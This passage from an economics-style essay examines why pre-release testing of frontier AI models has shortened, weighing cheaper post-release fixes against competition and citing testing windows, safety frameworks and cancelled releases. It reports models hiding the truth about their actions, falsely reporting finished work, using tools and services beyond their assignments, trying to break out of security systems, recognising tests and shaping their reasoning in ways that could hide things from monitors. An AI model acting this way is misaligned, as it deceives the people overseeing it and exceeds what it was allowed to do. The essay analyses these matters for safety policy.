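| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Under a week |
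| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The big drop in testing time came between GPT-4o and o1-preview, well before the complaints of April 2025. Since then, testing windows have ranged from three working days to about three weeks, with no clear trend. The comparison is rough because different groups ran different tests, and many developers never publish how long testing lasted.

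The GPT-4o entry seems to conflict with the allegation by the Raine family's lawyers that OpenAI tested that model for a week. Both could be true, because the outside experts worked on early versions while training continued, and the allegation may concern tests of the finished model.

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, at least 20 working days is appropriate for evaluating most serious risks. METR received GPT-5 four weeks, or about 20 working days, before its release and spent three of those weeks evaluating it. Evaluators had far less time with every later model in the table. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it didn't have enough time to develop the experiments it wanted.

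In July 2026 testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Several groups often share one connection to the model with a cap on its use, so a day of access may not allow a day of testing. Good tests are also getting more expensive. The testing company EquiStamp wanted to build a harder hacking test from unpublished software flaws, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, traces these problems to access being voluntary, so testers have to stay on good terms with the companies they are checking.

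### What the calendar leaves out

These figures don't include the developers' own testing, much of which now runs automatically. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card estimates that one part of the automated search for ways around the model's safeguards used 200,000 hours of computing on graphics chips, excluding the computing used by the AI models that carried out the attacks. A thousand chips could do this work in just over eight days, so the number of days spent testing would greatly understate the effort. Four private firms also attacked the safeguards, with feedback on which layer had blocked each attempt. None found a weakness serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

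Anthropic has moved in the same direction. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding ways past its filters against biological weapons. Anthropic wanted the system to match or beat the combined findings of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme by January 2027, and it reported reaching that goal in October 2026. Such a system can attack every new version without delaying a release, just as Deployment Simulation can replay old conversations overnight.

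A shorter testing period therefore doesn't prove that developers test less, if testing is measured by money spent or cases covered. But automation can leave gaps that a longer schedule would fill. It is best at finding more examples of faults the developer already knows to look for, whereas Apollo needed time to design new experiments. An outside tester may also reach conclusions that the developer would prefer to avoid.

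Additional tests also provide less information when a model recognises them as tests. In replays of internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning referred to possibly being in a test 8.8 percent of the time, compared with 2.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Why testing time can't identify the cause

In the basic formula, the amount the developer saves by catching a fault before release (c2 − c1) and the weekly cost of testing (c3) affect the best testing time only through their ratio. Dividing the saving by four therefore has the same effect as multiplying the weekly cost by four.

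The earlier example started with a repair cost of $16,000 and a weekly cost of $5,000. Suppose repairs stay expensive, but a rival is about to launch, and the developer now loses an extra $15,000 in sales for each week of delay. This raises the weekly cost to $20,000.

| | Repair cost | Weekly cost | Weeks of testing | Escaped faults | Repair bill after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 16 | 5 | 36.9 | 2.5 | 40 |
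| Cheaper repairs | 1 | 5 | 23.0 | 10 | 10 |
| Race with a rival | 16 | 20 | 23.0 | 10 | 160 |
| Both | 1 | 20 | 9.2 | 40 | 40 |

Cheaper repairs and competition each cut testing by 13.9 weeks and let four times as many faults escape, so the schedule and the number of escaped faults alone can't show which one was the cause. Faster tests can also shorten the schedule, but they let fewer faults escape, so counting escaped faults could distinguish faster tests from the other two explanations.

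The two 23-week schedules affect everyone else very differently. When a customer signs up with a rival because the developer is still testing, the developer loses a subscription, but the rival gains one and the customer still gets a model. Most of the extra 15 a week is therefore a transfer between companies, not a cost to society. If all of it is a transfer, the best schedule for society is still 36.9 weeks, and releasing after 23 weeks raises the cost to society from 334 to 415.

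Some of the loss may be real, for example because the rival's model suits the customer less well. If a fifth of the 15 is a real loss, the best schedule is 32.2 weeks, but the developer still stops testing at 23.

In this example the developer already pays for all the harm its faults do, so its shorter testing isn't moral hazard in the sense used so far, and making it liable wouldn't help. Its mistake, from society's point of view, is to count lost sales as lost value. If its rival reasons the same way, both release after 23 weeks, and each gives up 14 weeks of worthwhile testing without gaining customers from the other. A minimum testing period that applied to both could leave both better off, although neither would adopt it alone.

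### Evidence that would separate the causes

The repair bill is a poor clue to why testing got shorter. It falls from 40 to 10 when repairs get cheaper and rises to 160 in the race, because more faults escape and each still costs 16 to fix. However, a developer that plans to repair instead of test should spend heavily on the *ability* to repair, such as monitors, quick rollbacks, and staff who read complaints, as *Sell First, Fix Later* predicts. But a racing developer also gains more from cheap repairs because it has more faults to fix, so heavy spending on monitoring doesn't rule out a race.

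Which tests the developer cuts is a better clue to whether cheaper fixes or competition shortened testing. Suppose it tests in turn for two kinds of fault, with 100 faults of each kind. Patches can stop the harm from the first kind, but each fault of the second kind does lasting harm that costs 20 more than fixing it during testing. Cheaper fixes after release cut testing for the first kind from 36.9 weeks to 23 and leave testing for the second at 36.9. Competition cuts both to 23, because a week of delay loses the same number of customers whichever fault the developer is testing for.

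By this measure, the record of outside testing fits competition better than cheap fixes. SecureBio tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the UK institute tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking. These harms are among the hardest to undo with a later fix, yet SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 and the institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. A developer that cut only the tests it could replace with patches would have given these groups the most time.

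In their internal testing, however, both OpenAI and Anthropic aim much of their automated searching at cases where models help with weapons and hacking, which is where a careful developer would concentrate its effort. Outside testers may also get a short window partly because the finished model is ready late. We can't tell from the published figures whether total testing for lasting harm has fallen.

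The timing also favours competition as the explanation. OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023, even though it ran the model on its own servers and could change it after release, just as it could with o3 two years later. Developers have since improved their filters and monitors, but the number of companies with a comparable model has grown much more. Some of the fall in testing time may reflect experience, though, because OpenAI knew less about what to expect from GPT-4 than from most of its successors.

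Comparing hosted and open-weight models would be more informative. If cheap fixes explain short testing, we would expect developers to test longer before publishing a model's parameters, because they can't repair the copies afterwards. If competition explains it, we would expect no such difference. The blogger's list contains only hosted models, so it can't be used for this comparison.

### The model that OpenAI cancelled

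On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays the Wall Street Journal's account of internal tests in which the model hid the truth about its actions, used outside tools and services, and went beyond its assignments without asking permission. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the company wanted its models to be safe both internally and when it shipped them to users.

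A company that cared only about beating its rivals to market would have released the model. Holding it back also makes sense for a developer that relies on later fixes, because these faults are bad ones to leave until after release. A user who believes an agent's false report that it finished a job has no reason to complain, and an action the agent took on another company's system may be impossible to reverse. In the terms used earlier, D (the time to notice and repair the fault) and R (the lasting harm) are both large.

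But the cancellation may also have cost OpenAI less than it seems. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. Customers could use those instead, so fewer of them would have left for a rival. The case shows that competitive pressure doesn't always lead a company to release a model, but it is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if it were behind.

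Outside experts mostly welcomed the decision but didn't want to rely on it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, a collection of comments for journalists, Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative called for independent oversight of such choices and warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault doesn't necessarily remove the cause. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield said that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change he sees, and that governments should set the rules.

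Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone was debating the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison suits these faults because easy repairs help little when the fault is hidden. Baronchelli also noted that OpenAI hadn't released enough information to judge how likely the model was to cause harm.

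### The release of GPT-6 Astra

The earlier decision to release GPT-6 Astra is harder to interpret. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities. The company expanded its safety tests. It had already stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and it held back some larger training runs until 28 August.

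OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company used the delay to strengthen its protections. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of disguised requests for help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to break into the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to break in during 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. This test imitated the Hugging Face incident, so it is stronger evidence against a repeat of that fault than against new ones.

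OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. By then it had confirmed that Astra met its critical threshold and had found that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor. One test measured how often models followed an instruction about how to write their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. In reasoning of moderate length, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 percent of the time, Sol 16.1 percent and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7 percent. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to hide something from a monitor that reads it.

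OpenAI gave several reasons for going ahead. Most of the worrying results came from tests in which the model was told to evade its monitors, and Astra broke security restrictions less often than Sol in OpenAI's other tests. Monitors that could see the model's actions as well as its reasoning did much better, and a strict monitor that saw everything caught nearly all the attempted sabotage. OpenAI also said it would not accept further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit", which it did not specify, unless it found new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations.

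OpenAI spends heavily on monitoring, which can pause or end a conversation that looks dangerous, and this fits the cheap-fix explanation. But relying on repairs is harder to justify when the model is harder to monitor. According to the system card, the monitor may also miss bad behaviour, and harm can occur before it steps in. If ease of repair had been the main consideration, OpenAI should have tested a harder-to-monitor model for longer before release, and perhaps it did. It hasn't published a schedule that would show how much of the delay was due to the model being harder to monitor.

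OpenAI was clearly thinking about competition as well. According to Semafor, it presented Astra as better than Anthropic's most advanced models. Yet it announced its pause in August, only days after Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom, who thought even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. If he is right, competition for staff can lengthen testing even as competition for customers shortens it. Freedman expected how long such efforts last to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's behaviour internally. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that what matters is whether developers give themselves enough time to meet a reasonable standard, not the length of the delay.

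### Promises that depend on rivals

The companies' published safety frameworks provide more direct evidence about competition. They describe which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what protections it requires. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of them. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. All twelve allow later changes, so a company can revise the conditions before it has to meet them.

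Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy had a similar clause, on the ground that the company would then add little to the risk.

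This reasoning resembles the earlier argument about attackers who can get a similar model elsewhere. It is somewhat persuasive for misuse but much less so for a model's own mistakes. If a developer's agent deletes a customer's files, the developer has caused that loss, whatever its rivals have released.

OpenAI's condition would also limit a race if every company adopted it, because no company could drop below the least careful developer. But the company that wants to relax its safeguards also judges whether they are still better than a rival's, and it may know little about the rival's safeguards. A rival's release triggers the clauses, regardless of how quickly problems can be repaired, which shows that companies expected competition to affect their safety decisions. The clauses concern safeguards, not weeks of testing, so they don't prove that competition shortened any particular schedule.

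In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that such commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. The race example makes the same argument, since a week's delay hurts a company much more if it waits alone than if everybody waits. This is a stronger reason to seek a rule that binds all developers than to abandon the promise before such a rule exists, because a promise that lapses under competitive pressure gives little protection when that pressure is high.

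Anthropic has still kept models back since then. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited a four-month delay of Mythos in defending the company's "race to the top", the idea that a careful company at the frontier pushes rivals to improve. Mythos was well ahead of its rivals, so Anthropic risked losing fewer customers by waiting than a company trying to catch up. On 30 November the company went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep pace with development, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also plans to publish a framework on the speed of its research by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

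Amodei (2026) explains the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which also proposes principles for legislation. Amodei argues that the size of AI's risks depends on how developers build and test their models, including whether they are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. A legal requirement to do so would remove much of the commercial disadvantage of waiting, at least among the companies it covered, but it would do less about rivals in other countries.

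Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who defended the staged release of GPT-2, is only partly persuaded. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) had already judged that a leaked draft bill prepared by Anthropic might be no better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. A national rule can stop companies from undercutting one another on testing, but if it also replaces stricter state rules, it could require less of some developers than those rules would have.
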